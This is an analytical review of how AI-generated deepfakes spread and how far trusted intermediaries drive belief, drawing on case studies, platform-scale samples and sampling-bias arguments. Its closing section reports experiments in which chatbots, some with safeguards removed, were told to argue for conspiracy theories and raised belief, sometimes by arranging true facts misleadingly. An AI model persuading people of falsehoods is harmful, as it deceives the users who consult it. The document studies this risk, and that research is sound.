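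Without an hour-by-hour count of views, we can't tell whether the newspapers set off the spread or followed it. The fact-checker Uzair Rizvi says in the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* that falsehoods about the fighting mostly started on X and then spread to television, Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Jency Jacob, the managing editor of the fact-checking site BOOM, suspects that anchors now read out items sent directly to their phones, without an editor vetting them. Tech Policy Press' *The Information Crisis That Brought India and Pakistan to the Brink* describes a loop in which newsrooms pick up a fake from social media and then validate it with their reputations.

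If that is what happened here, the outlets still mattered, even though they came second. Almost half of Indian internet users get news from television, and many of them may never have seen the posts on X. The newsrooms would then have taken the claim to people X could not reach and appeared to endorse it.

It is uncertain how much the deepfake's quality helped. Nighat Dad, founder of Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation, told Hogan (2025), in *Misinformation war rages online amid India-Pakistan tensions*, that the lip sync was "nearly perfect" and that only the dialect and some mispronounced Urdu words gave it away. Those clues would have meant little to a Bengali-language newsroom in a hurry. But Indian outlets also presented a 2023 picture of a naval drill as an attack on Karachi, and footage from Gaza as Indian strikes. These images were authentic, not AI-generated, so they looked real.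 They show that editors weren't checking where images came from, but not that editors would have accepted a crude fake.

Nobody seems to have measured whether viewers believed the confession. Dad thinks it worked. But the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the Indian broadcaster NDTV, citing unnamed sources, had also announced that a Pakistani F-16 had been shot down, so Indian viewers had other reasons to think Pakistan was losing aircraft. There is some evidence that other falsehoods caused fear. According to Hogan, claims based on old footage briefly led people in Karachi and Peshawar to expect imminent attacks, and some later posted videos of themselves calmly drinking tea.

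Another AI fake from the same days, an image of Rawalpindi's cricket stadium in ruins, received 9.6 million views on one user's X account, more than eleven times as many as the top post of the spokesman's video. Khan and colleagues mention no broadcaster that carried the image, and it evidently did not need one to reach millions. It is unknown how much the user's followers trusted him.

### A recording before the Slovak vote

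Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, a recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, leader of Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss election fraud with the journalist Monika Tódová. The conversation never took place. Robert Fico, whom many observers regarded as pro-Russian, won the election. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) gave the popular account that a digitally altered video had "swung" the election.

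Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, traced the recording to 12:05 on 28 September, when it passed from a hidden Telegram account to the public channel of Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister and Supreme Court president with more than 10,000 followers there. The recording also travelled by chain email. According to the International Press Institute (IPI) in *Deepfake audio of Dennik N journalist offers worrying example of AI abuse*, it spread on Facebook mainly through personal accounts, and the most successful post there came from Marček, a former member of parliament. IPI considers it almost impossible to identify the original source with certainty, partly because the recording started on Telegram.

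This trace fits the claim about trusted intermediaries better than the airman's picture does, because a well-known former judge appears near the beginning and a former politician at the largest known jump on Facebook. It can't show whether either of them believed the recording. Most of the Facebook spread came from ordinary users, so some of it might have happened without Marček.

The popular account is also true only if the recording changed enough votes. Kőváry Sólymos writes that tens of thousands of people heard it. Fico's party finished about five percentage points ahead of Šimečka's, a gap of nearly 150,000 votes. To create that gap, the recording would have had to make about 75,000 people switch from Šimečka's party to Fico's, possibly almost everyone who heard it. It may also have reached more people through private messages, which nobody could count, but most of them probably were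 not wavering between those two parties.

De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, object to the popular account on different grounds, arguing that it overlooks what had already made Slovak voters especially receptive to pro-Russian disinformation. A fake that seemed to change minds may therefore have reached people who were ready to believe it. They list politicians' part in amplifying deepfakes among the under-researched questions the case raises, alongside encrypted messaging and the effects of misinformation where trust is low, but they don't conclude that politicians are the main pathway either.

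IPI suggests that one purpose of the recording was to discredit Tódová, the most attacked journalist in Slovakia in the months before the vote. The damage to her did not depend on whether the recording changed the election result, so someone who asks only about the result may miss it.

### Officials who post their own images

Euronews' *Russia shares AI-generated Putin selfie* (2026) treats the Russian embassy's picture of Putin with other leaders as part of a growing trend of public figures and institutions using AI in their own communications. Researchers say this can undermine public trust. When an official commissions and publishes an image, there is little to trace, because the trusted messenger is also the source of the image and the first to post it.

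It is less clear whether anyone is deceived. In July 2026 Trump posted AI-generated images of strikes on Iran and American military power, along with campaign-style messages. Deccan Chronicle's *Trump Pushes 'Trump 2028' With AI War Art* (2026) calls them art, and many viewers may have seen them as a boast rather than a record of events.

Other synthetic images accompany a specific false claim. IBTimes UK's *Trump Shares AI-Generated Images of Himself Comforting Injured Boy* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Trump shared synthetic pictures and a viral claim that he had flown the son of the politician Markwayne Mullin to rehabilitation. Mullin had testified that the family drove. Since the claim was already viral, Trump may not have commissioned the pictures. But he could hardly have been deceived as Abbott was, because he would know whether he had flown the boy. The pictures' realism adds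 little, since supporters who believe the story are mostly relying on Trump's word about his own conduct, which is about the strongest kind of vouching. No one has measured how many supporters believed it.

State media can also present a synthetic recording made by someone else as evidence. In March 2024 a member of the Sudanese public made one in which Hemedti, commander of the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, seemed to conspire with civilian politicians. According to *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, others shared the recording as authentic despite a declaration that it was made with AI, and national television helped to promote it. The maker may have meant it as satire or a warning, but it became deceptive when people shared it without the declaration.

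### Clips without a known carrier

In August 2026, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels circulated deepfakes of two Ukrainian lawmakers who seemed to call for surrender and peace talks. The clips drew about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026), which cites NewsGuard, a company that tracks unreliable news sources. The article mentions no politician or broadcaster sharing them, so this could be a case of a fake spreading without a trusted intermediary.

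It is a weak one, though. Someone who has read a Telegram channel every day for years may trust it as much as others trust a radio host, even if nobody knows who runs it. The clips also relied on the authority of the lawmakers they imitated. And readers of pro-Kremlin channels may already have agreed with the message, so the view count doesn't show that the clips reached the Ukrainians whose support for the war they seemed designed to weaken. The clips also got only about a sixth as many views as a television meteorologist's single post of the airman's picture. That might mean that fakes reach fewer people unless someone prominent shares them, or only that Americans on X are a larger audience.

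### Calling real evidence fake

A denier falsely claims that a real recording is fake, rather than sharing a fake one. The advantage this gives the denier, called the liar's dividend, depends on the audience knowing that convincing fakes exist, but it doesn't require anyone to make one.

In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), the political scientists Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians benefit from dismissing real scandals as fake. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults read about real scandals involving politicians and then a hypothetical response, such as a claim that the story was misinformation. A politician could create uncertainty by saying that nobody can know what is true any more, or rally supporters by saying that opponents invented the story to destroy him. Both strategies raised support for the politician across party lines, and by more than silence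 or an apology did.

The strategies worked against written reports of a scandal but were largely ineffective against video. The most obvious explanation is that people thought video was hard to fake. Schiff and colleagues ran these experiments before the video models of 2025 and 2026 appeared, so the strategies may now work better against video. Realism would then matter in a way that tracing individual fakes can't detect, because lifelike fakes elsewhere make a denial easier to believe.

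In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol used both strategies in response to a leaked recording of himself and two others discussing the 2018 revolution and prominent political leaders. He called it an AI fake, pointing out that his voice was easy to sample and the technology had advanced, and he blamed his opponents. His denial failed when investigations found that the recording was authentic.

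In *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, Eilaf Mohamed classified 105 of the most-liked comments on Ardol's statement. Ninety-six expressed distrust of the statement and two accepted it. The most common reason for distrust was that AI could not have produced the recording, which had overlapping voices, inside jokes, local slang and a satnav talking in the background. Others cited Ardol's reputation. One told him that a forger would only bother to fake somebody important.

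Commenters are not a random sample, and people who dislike a politician are more likely to write under his posts, so the figure does not mean that 91 percent of Sudanese people rejected the claim. The technical argument was based on what AI could do in 2023, and it would be less effective against a politician who made the same denial today.

Denial worked much better in another Sudanese case. Early in the war, supporters of the army claimed that Hemedti was dead and that any later footage of him was AI-generated or otherwise faked. Prominent politicians endorsed the claim. The fact-checking organisation Beam Reports later surveyed 378 people who had seen a video of him after his supposed death, and only 52.6 percent believed the video was real.

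The difference may be due to who was denying the evidence. Ardol was defending himself, and his audience already distrusted him. In Hemedti's case, several public figures vouched for the denial, and many people wanted it to be true. A denier seems to need credibility as much as someone sharing a fake does, but the two cases were measured so differently that they can only suggest this.

### How traces go wrong

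Comments are a poor measure of belief in fakes, as they are of belief in denials. In March 2024 the Israeli news presenter Jonny Gould shared an AI-generated recording in which Sudan's army chief seemed to order an attack on civilians. Of the 106 comments that Mohamed classified, 82.1 percent expressed distrust of the post. That figure doesn't show how many people recognized the fake, because it covers distrust of the post as a whole. Some of these commenters believed the recording was real and objected only to Gould's caption, arguing that the general was right to take over buildings that his enemies would otherwise occupy. Only about a tenth of the reasons commenters gave for their distrust concerned AI.

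Likes are an even worse guide to what a carrier meant. A politician may like a post to save it for later, or an assistant may like it by accident. Abbott, Paxton and Lawler, by contrast, reposted the airman's picture to their own followers with approving words. Listing everyone who "engaged with" a fake would mix up these cases and exaggerate the number of endorsements.

Fact-checks and news reports send new viewers to the fake. ISD's view counts for the Pakistani spokesman's video run to 14 May, five days after BOOM published its correction, so they may include people who knew it was fake and watched out of curiosity. The 21,000 reshares of the airman's picture may also include people who were mocking the politicians. The count for Bolaris's post is more useful, because the post had passed 791,000 views before anyone flagged it. The safest approach is to stop the count at the first prominent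 correction and record later views separately.

The most serious problem is how cases come to attention. Journalists covered the airman's picture because a governor had shared it, but a fake that spreads through thousands of family chat groups may never make the news. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 fakes circulate in a year and prominent people share 100 of them. If journalists cover half of those 100 but only one in twenty of the other 900, they will cover 50 fakes that prominent people shared and 45 that they didn't. A researcher who relies on press coverage will conclude that prominent people shared 53 percent of fakes, when the true figure is 10 percent. Tracing more fakes from press coverage won't correct this error, because the sample has to be drawn without regard to who shared each fake.

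## Counting who spreads fakes in large samples

Tracing one fake can show how it spread, but not whether most fakes spread that way. To find that out, researchers have to collect many fakes using a rule that ignores who shared them, and then count who spread them.

The count can test the claim about trusted intermediaries only if the sample records four things about every fake. The first is its origin, or at least the earliest copy anyone can find. The second is who spread it, especially the accounts that brought it a large audience, which often aren't the ones that posted it first. The third is its reach, preferably as the number of people who saw each copy. The fourth is some measure of how much those people trusted whoever showed it to them.

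### Large accounts and trusted ones

Trust is the hardest of these to measure because it depends on the particular viewer as well as the account. Researchers usually count followers, likes or reposts instead, but a large account is often not a trusted one. People follow politicians they detest to keep an eye on them. A small-town pharmacist may have only 300 followers, nearly all of whom would believe her about a contaminated medicine.

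For *The Meme Is the Message*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 239,526 Instagram images about the American election from April to August 2024. They identified 139 "opinion leaders", accounts that ranked in the top 50 for number of posts, total likes or average likes per post. Katz and Lazarsfeld used the same term for people whose acquaintances reported being influenced by them, but an account could get onto the Instagram list just by posting constantly. The list is a sensible guide to who supplied the most popular material, but it doesn't show whether anybody believed them.

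The popularity of an image also didn't show that people believed it. AI-generated images drew no more engagement than others unless they were also memes, and people usually share memes for reasons other than mistaking them for photographs.

### Misleading posts on X

The strongest large-sample evidence against the claim comes from 82,076 misleading posts on X that users had corrected through Community Notes, where some users write notes and others rate how helpful they are. The researchers used a language model to identify posts whose notes indicated AI-generated material. It flagged about 7 percent of the posts, or roughly 6,000.

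| | AI-generated | Other misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| Average followers of the account | 596,000 | 882,000 |
| Average views per post | 2.8 million | 2.0 million |
| Low believability | 77% | 62% |
| High believability | 6% | 6% |

The AI-generated posts came from smaller accounts but reached more people. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as account size, topic and the use of images or video, AI-generated posts still got 12 percent more views, 16 percent more reposts and 19 percent more likes. If fakes depended on prominent people to spread, the successful ones should have come from larger accounts than usual.

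Even if every follower had seen each AI-generated post once, followers would have accounted for only about 21 percent of its views, compared with 44 percent for other misleading posts. The remaining views came from non-followers or repeat views. People are less likely to trust an account they don't follow, so the posting account's reputation probably did little to make most viewers believe the post.

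But the sample records only who posted each copy, not who reposted it. Some of those viewers may have seen a post because a politician or friend they do follow passed it on. If a small account posts a picture and a senator reposts it, the picture would count as evidence against the claim, although the senator may have done most of the harm. An account with 596,000 followers is also small only by comparison, and a few accounts with tens of millions of followers raise that average a great deal.

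Community Notes also affects which small accounts appear in the sample. Somebody has to see a post before writing a note on it, so a small account's post is likely to enter the sample only once it has spread. The many fakes that small accounts posted to almost nobody are missing. The sample therefore shows that small accounts can reach millions with an AI fake, but not that they usually do.

Posts that the language model rated as hardly believable got more likes and views than those it rated as moderately or highly believable. AI-generated posts were about twice as likely as the others to be about entertainment, and a third as likely to be about health. A funny fake can get two million views without misleading many people, so view counts are a poor measure of harm. But they do suggest that a fake can reach a huge audience without a famous account or much realism.

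Verified accounts received more views than similar unverified ones, but fewer likes and reposts. The researchers suspect that X's software shows verified accounts' posts to more people. If so, some of a prominent account's apparent influence comes from the platform.

### A tenth of the people who share images

A few accounts might still do most of the spreading. In *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) examined 24.7 million posts about the American election from July to September 2024, along with 2.5 million images. They used GPT-4o to classify the images and a separate model for the text. About 12 percent of the images were AI-generated, compared with 1.4 percent of the texts. About 10 percent of the people who shared images shared 80 percent of the AI-generated ones.

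This concentration is weaker than it sounds. About 379,000 users shared images whose origin the researchers could classify, so 10 percent is about 38,000 people. Only 88,000 users shared any AI-generated images, so the heavy sharers made up more than two in five of that group. The heavy sharers averaged about six AI-generated images each over three months, and the rest averaged about one. (The 10 percent can't refer to the 88,000, because the other nine-tenths would then have averaged less than one image each.) By contrast, Chen and colleagues cite research on the 2016 election that found 0.1 percent of Twitter users shared nearly 80 percent of the fake news.

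They also looked for a much smaller group, which they call superspreaders, by ranking accounts on the *h-index*, a measure academics use to rank researchers. An account scores 5 if it has posted five AI-generated images that each drew at least five reposts. The top 1 percent of eligible accounts came to 128.

Of these 128 accounts, 83 percent paid for X Premium, which gives subscribers priority in replies and searches. Sixty-four leaned right, 24 leaned left and 40 showed no clear affiliation. The superspreaders also scored higher than other sharers on a test for automated behaviour, and a noticeable cluster of them scored around 0.6, where any score above 0.5 suggests a bot.

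Paid priority and automation increase reach without anybody trusting the account, so these traits fit poorly with the idea of a trusted intermediary. They don't rule it out, because partisans may well trust an account that posts what they like every day, even if it is automated. The researchers judged political leaning only for superspreaders, so they can't show that these accounts leaned further right than ordinary people who shared AI images. People who already have an audience may also be more likely to pay for Premium, in which case the subscription would be a result of their success.

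The images were not necessarily false, either. A picture of a candidate as a superhero counts in this sample just as a fabricated arrest does. GPT-4o made few errors in a test on 2,400 images, half of them AI-generated, but most of the images on X were authentic, which gave it many more chances to flag an authentic image by mistake. If it mislabeled about 4 percent of authentic images and 4 percent of AI-generated ones, the true share of AI-generated images was about 9 percent, and nearly three in ten of those it flagged were authentic.

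### Prominent people and COVID-19 falsehoods

The best-known figures in favour of the claim predate current AI tools. The University of Oxford's *Types, sources, and claims of COVID-19 misinformation* describes a 2020 analysis by J. Scott Brennen, Felix Simon and two colleagues at the Reuters Institute. It covered 225 English-language claims that fact-checkers had rated false or misleading between January and March 2020. According to the Media Diversity Institute's summary, claims from politicians and other prominent people made up 20 percent of the sample but drew 69 percent of the social media engagement.

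This means a prominent person's falsehood drew about nine times as much engagement as other people's. A gap that large probably reflects a real difference in who gets attention. But engagement includes replies that argue or mock, and famous accounts get more engagement whatever they post. The figures are therefore good evidence that prominent people spread falsehoods further, but very weak evidence that they make them more believable.

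Fact-checkers also tend to concentrate on prominent people. Suppose they missed nine in ten of the falsehoods that ordinary people spread. If the missed falsehoods drew a tenth as much engagement on average as those they caught, prominent people's share of all engagement would fall from 69 percent to about 54. If the missed falsehoods drew just as much, it would fall to 18 percent. The lower figure is unlikely, because fact-checkers look for claims that are spreading, but the result depends on falsehoods that nobody collected.

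Also, about 59 percent of the claims in the sample twisted or reworked true information rather than making something up. A politician can make such a claim in one sentence of an interview, without a picture, so prominent people may dominate this kind of falsehood more than they dominate synthetic images.

### Party accounts in four countries

Far fewer samples record whether a fake came from an official source. Anstead and Cammaerts (2025), in *Visual Misinformation and Election Campaigns*, record this for the 402 items their dummy accounts were shown during four election campaigns in 2024. The items include misleading graphs and conventionally edited pictures as well as AI-generated material.

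| Country | Items | From official party or candidate accounts | AI-generated | Judged credible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 76 | nearly 70% | 47% | 30% |
| Belgium | 24 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Britain | 161 | 20% | 41% | 14% |
| United States | 141 | 9% | 60% | 37% |

About 27 percent of all the items came from official accounts, so most visual falsehoods in the sample came from other accounts. France is a clear exception, because French supporters apparently got most of their visual falsehoods directly from parties and candidates, and supporters trust their own party's account. Anstead and Cammaerts think that parties are still central to political communication in France and Belgium, whereas activists, supporters and possibly bots or foreign actors supply more of it in Britain and the United States. The main way fakes spread may therefore differ by country, which would make a worldwide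 answer misleading.

The method probably inflated the official share in every country. The dummy accounts followed prominent political users and never liked, shared or commented on anything, so the platforms had little else to base their recommendations on. In the United States, however, the near-absence of Truth Social, Trump's favourite platform, would tend to make the sample understate what politicians spread. Truth Social shut the researchers out after a few days, and they collected only six items there.

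People may also trust an unofficial account, and Anstead and Cammaerts did not try to measure that trust. They counted each item once, however many people saw it, so a party's post with two million views has the same weight as a supporter's post with fifty.

The credibility figures also need care. Anstead and Cammaerts report that they coded 69 percent of the American AI-generated items as credible, compared with 16 percent of the other American items. Since AI-generated items made up 60 percent of the American sample, at least 41 percent of the whole sample should have been coded as credible, but the reported total is 37 percent. The gap is wide enough that AI items were probably still more credible than other items in the United States, where official accounts mattered least. In Britain AI items were less credible than other items, and in France and Belgium the two differed little.

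### Lists of election deepfakes

Other researchers have worked from lists that journalists or academics compiled. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every use of AI in the 2024 elections worldwide that *WIRED* magazine had recorded. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Some candidates had used AI to translate a speech, for example, and Venezuelan journalists had used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals.

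Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that, in each of the 39 deceptive cases, making the same content without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. A voice impersonator could have recorded the fake Biden call, and a campaign could have handed out "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts instead of generating pictures of Taylor Swift's fans wearing them. Like Simon and Altay, they conclude that distribution limits deception more than production does, and that falsehoods mostly reach people who already agree with them. They also cite a News Literacy Project count that found cheapfakes seven times as often as AI-generated content in falsehoods about the American election.

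This is good evidence that AI was not essential to the known cases of 2024. It is much weaker evidence about the role of trusted people, because the review classified each item's purpose and cost but did not count who spread it. A cheap fake might depend on a famous person sharing it, a receptive audience or a platform's recommendations, and its cost would be the same in each case. A thousand different videos, one for every town, would also be expensive at a few hundred dollars each.

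*WIRED* could list only the uses that somebody had noticed and reported. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their low total might mean that deepfakes were rare or that the list had many gaps. A similar list from the German Marshall Fund had 133 entries, though it began earlier, in September 2023.

Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, sorted 70 deepfakes from the American election by whether they looked realistic and whether they flattered or attacked their subject. The deepfakes came from a database of political deepfakes at Purdue University. Only 11.6 percent, about eight items, were both realistic and hostile, the kind most people fear. Another 10.1 percent were realistic and flattering. The remaining 78.3 percent were unrealistic, such as those showing a candidate as a film villain or a superhero.

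This seems to contradict Anstead and Cammaerts, who judged most AI-generated items in American feeds to be credible. The two teams studied the same election but collected their material differently. The dummy accounts gathered pictures that research assistants had already recognised as misinformation, and the assistants may well have passed over some obvious fantasies. People compiling a database of deepfakes have every reason to include them. Estimates of how realistic AI fakes are therefore depend heavily on whether cartoons count as fakes.

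Wack and colleagues note that officials at every level of American government have used deepfakes of all four kinds. Andrew Cuomo's team released realistic ones during the New York mayoral race, and the White House shared pictures of Trump as a Jedi and as Superman. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a reason why so many such images are obviously fake. It reports that influencers, political consultants and other creators make their use of AI plain, or use it to promote someone, to limit legal risk and damage to their reputations. If so, having a reputation to lose makes people less likely to post a deceptive fake, and the trusted figures in these lists may often be spreading images that were never meant to fool anyone.

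*Generative Propaganda* also disputes the idea that quality, cost and distribution are the main limits on deepfakes. It treats social context as a bottleneck on whether content spreads or resonates. Social context is broader than a trusted messenger, because a fake can fit what a community already thinks without any prominent person endorsing it.

### Judging harm

Few of these studies assess harm. In the study of misleading posts on X, the language model rated each post's potential to cause real-world damage. It put about 5 percent of both the AI-generated posts and the others in the highest category, but rated 38 percent of the AI-generated posts as low in harm, compared with 28 percent of the others. The ratings are based on each post's words and pictures, not on how many people believed it. The researchers compared the accounts behind AI-generated posts with those behind other posts,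 but did not compare the accounts behind harmful posts with those behind harmless ones.

Cunliffe-Jones and O'Leary's team considered the audience when they judged that 46 of their 112 British items could cause or contribute to a specific harm, such as vigilante violence, financial scams or damage to people's health. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* also reports that 94 of the 112 items gave a substantially false impression, and that people saw the items tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026.

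The figures in its executive summary cover what the items claimed, whom they might harm and how, but not who spread them, so the 46 can't show whether trusted people were responsible. Full Fact could come close to testing this directly by identifying the accounts behind most of the views of each of the 46, and of each of the 66 that seemed unlikely to do harm. If prominent people turned up much more often among the 46, that would support the claim. Reviewers would have to judge the harm without knowing who had shared each item, since they might otherwise rate a fake as dangerous because a minister had shared it.

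According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report found little evidence so far that AI-generated content is manipulating people at scale, although such content does change beliefs in experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the role of AI systems that distribute content, such as those of social media platforms, as one of the gaps in research. Researchers who can't see what a platform recommends, and to whom, would struggle to find a moderate effect even if it existed. So the lack of evidence is a strong reason to doubt enormous effects but only a weak reason to doubt smaller ones.

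### Fakes that nobody recognised

Every sample of AI fakes is biased because it includes only items that someone or something identified as AI-generated. Note-writers on X, journalists, fact-checkers and detection models may miss the most lifelike fakes, which matter most for deciding whether realism is dangerous.

Suppose that half of all fakes are crude and half are lifelike, and that people spot 80 percent of the crude ones but only 25 percent of the lifelike ones, about the rate at which viewers caught the hardest clips in the experiment by Shykula's team. Lifelike fakes will then make up only 24 percent of the sample, because it includes only the fakes people spotted. Researchers who find that AI fakes are mostly unconvincing may do so partly because they miss the convincing ones.

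The bias can also make trusted carriers look more important than they are. When a governor posts a fake picture, thousands of people examine it and one of them will probably notice a flaw such as an extra finger, while the same picture may never get a close look in a family group chat. Fakes that prominent people share are therefore more likely to end up in a sample, even if researchers aren't looking for prominent people.

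Most of the samples are also old by the standards of the technology. Chen, Chang, Anstead, Wack and Kapoor and their colleagues all studied the 2024 elections, while Brennen's sample comes from 2020. Full Fact's *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* reports that AI misinformation increased sharply that year. This doesn't necessarily mean that different kinds of people now spread fakes, but the proportions may have changed.

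### What an adequate sample would need

A better sample would start from views instead of posts. A platform would draw a random set of views from a given month, and reviewers would check the viewed items for false claims and signs of AI. A view of an anonymous account's video would have the same chance of selection as a view of a president's, and a post that almost nobody saw would rarely appear. Reviewers would also need some way to catch lifelike fakes, such as provenance records or checks against what happened, because looking closely at the picture is not enough.

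For each view, the platform would record whether the item came from an account the viewer follows, someone's repost, a recommendation or an advertisement. Researchers would then ask a sample of viewers how much they trust the account it came from on that subject. They should ask about many accounts at once, so that the question doesn't reveal which post they are studying. They would also need comparable non-AI falsehoods, to see whether AI fakes depend on trusted people more or less than other falsehoods do.

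When researchers estimate the share of views that came through a trusted person, the number of different fakes affects the precision more than the number of views does. With 10,000 unrelated views, the margin of error would be about one percentage point. But views of the same fake resemble each other, because one broadcaster may have supplied most of them. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of views by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of views per fake and ρ measures how alike those views are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.

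If ρ, the correlation between views of the same fake, is 0.3, then 10,000 views spread over 500 fakes give about as much information as 1,500 unrelated views, for a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. If the same 10,000 views cover only 50 fakes, they give as much information as about 165 unrelated views, and the margin grows to nearly 8 points. A list of 78 cases is therefore a small sample, even if it includes every view of each case.

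No platform's records would cover everything. A radio broadcast leaves no list of listeners, and nobody outside an encrypted chat can count what is shared in it. Researchers could fill some of the gap by asking a panel of people to report the political images they receive in private groups and what they hear on the radio, though people forget and may be embarrassed by what their relatives send.

Platform data has also become harder for researchers to get. In August 2024, less than three months before the election Chang and colleagues were studying, Meta closed CrowdTangle, the tool that had supplied their images. Anstead and Cammaerts used dummy accounts because many platforms had shut the interfaces researchers once used to download data in bulk, or had made them prohibitively expensive.

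## Looking for routes that need no trusted person

The large samples count fakes that people posted publicly. They miss nearly all cases involving a conversation with a chatbot, a call from a cloned voice or a private friendship with an invented person, because these leave no public post. Such cases bear on the claim that trusted intermediaries are the main source of credibility, because people come to believe these falsehoods without help from a politician or broadcaster.

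### Talking someone into a false belief

Unlike a video, a chatbot can answer a person's doubts as they come up. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested how well this works for falsehoods. Across four experiments, they asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Each participant then discussed the theory in writing with a chatbot and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to argue for or against the theory. An AI fact-checking tool classed 91 percent of the theories as false.

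| Chatbot | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |

OpenAI's safeguards made little difference to GPT-4o, which argued for the theory in 97 percent of conversations when told to. But GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory whatever its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points among people it was supposed to convince.

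A rise of 13.6 points is about 1.2 standard deviations, six times the effect of the BBC label on false WhatsApp messages. Most of that difference comes from the choice of participants. Everyone began unsure, so the standard deviation of their ratings was only about 11 points. The BBC label added 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 4, or 6 points out of 100, so the conversation moved belief a little more than twice as far. It also took much longer than reading one message. The experiments can't show how the chatbots would have done with people who thought the theory was nonsense.

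No trusted human took part, and the chatbot did not need to pass for one. But people who trusted AI more at the start moved further in whichever direction the chatbot pushed them, while frequent users of AI moved less.

Trust in AI also rose after the conversations. In the experiment with the unguarded model, it increased by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people the chatbot had misled and by 0.37 among those it had argued out of a theory. Participants gave these ratings before learning of any deception. The difference is tiny (about 0.09 standard deviations), and the paper is inconsistent about its direction, since one analysis pooling all four experiments favours the chatbot that argued against the theory. It is safer to conclude only that being misled did not reduce trust.

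Two results limit the danger. When a second conversation immediately corrected the chatbot's false claims, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its original level. People who had come to believe a theory were also not much keener to post about it, so a chatbot may persuade people without leading them to spread the theory. After talking to Claude, for example, the proportion who said they would share a post supporting the theory rose by 8.8 percentage points, which could be chance. Across all four models in that experiment, conversations against a theory cut that proportion by 23.9 points.

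### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Most research on chatbot persuasion concerns political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 91,000 conversations between British adults and 19 models on 707 issues. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and the advantage was 52 percent for GPT-4.5. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36 to 42 percent of the original change in opinion.

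Chatbots persuaded mostly by supplying a lot of information. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point in total. But settings that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. When the researchers told a 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent.

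The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product. Telling a model to invent information did not make it significantly more persuasive. This appears to conflict with the conspiracy experiments, where an instruction to stick to accurate arguments cut the gain in belief by about two-thirds. The difference may be due to the topics, since far more true facts support a tax on sugar than support the claim that the government sprays mind-altering chemicals from aircraft. Even so, the chatbot told to stick to accurate arguments raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, partly by arranging true facts misleadingly, so a fact-checker who examined its claims one at a time would often have found nothing wrong.

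In separate experiments before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, chatbots argued for particular candidates. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that conversations moved support by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. They put the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) adds that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which voters might not know outside an experiment.

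Chatbots now also beat expert human persuaders in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to research their subjects. The AI still moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it lost its lead over debaters who had trained against it.

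*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports an experiment on three policy issues in which talking to Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed people's views no more than watching a 30- to 60-second campaign advertisement. The advertisement took less time, and a campaign can show it to people who never asked to discuss politics.

Time is probably the main limit on this route. In the worked example, 600,000 people believe the realistic fake when an intermediary shares it. Suppose, with an invented success rate, that one chatbot conversation in five convinces someone. A propagandist would then need 3 million conversations to convince as many people. At nine minutes each, the average in the 2025 experiments, people would spend 450,000 hours in these conversations, compared with about 17,000 hours for two million people to watch a 30-second clip. Hackenburg,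 Tappin and their colleagues doubt that many people would choose to hold long political discussions with a chatbot outside a survey.

### Chatbots that people already consult

A propagandist doesn't need to recruit anyone if people already put their questions to a chatbot. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10 percent of people in its international survey use chatbots for news every week, up from 7 percent a year earlier, though only 1 percent call them their main source. Among users, 44 percent trust news from chatbots, compared with 17 percent of non-users. People who distrust chatbots mostly don't use them, so these figures don't show that using one builds trust.

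About a third of people who use chatbots for news ask them how reliable a source is. When a chatbot answers, it either vouches for someone else's claim or declines to.

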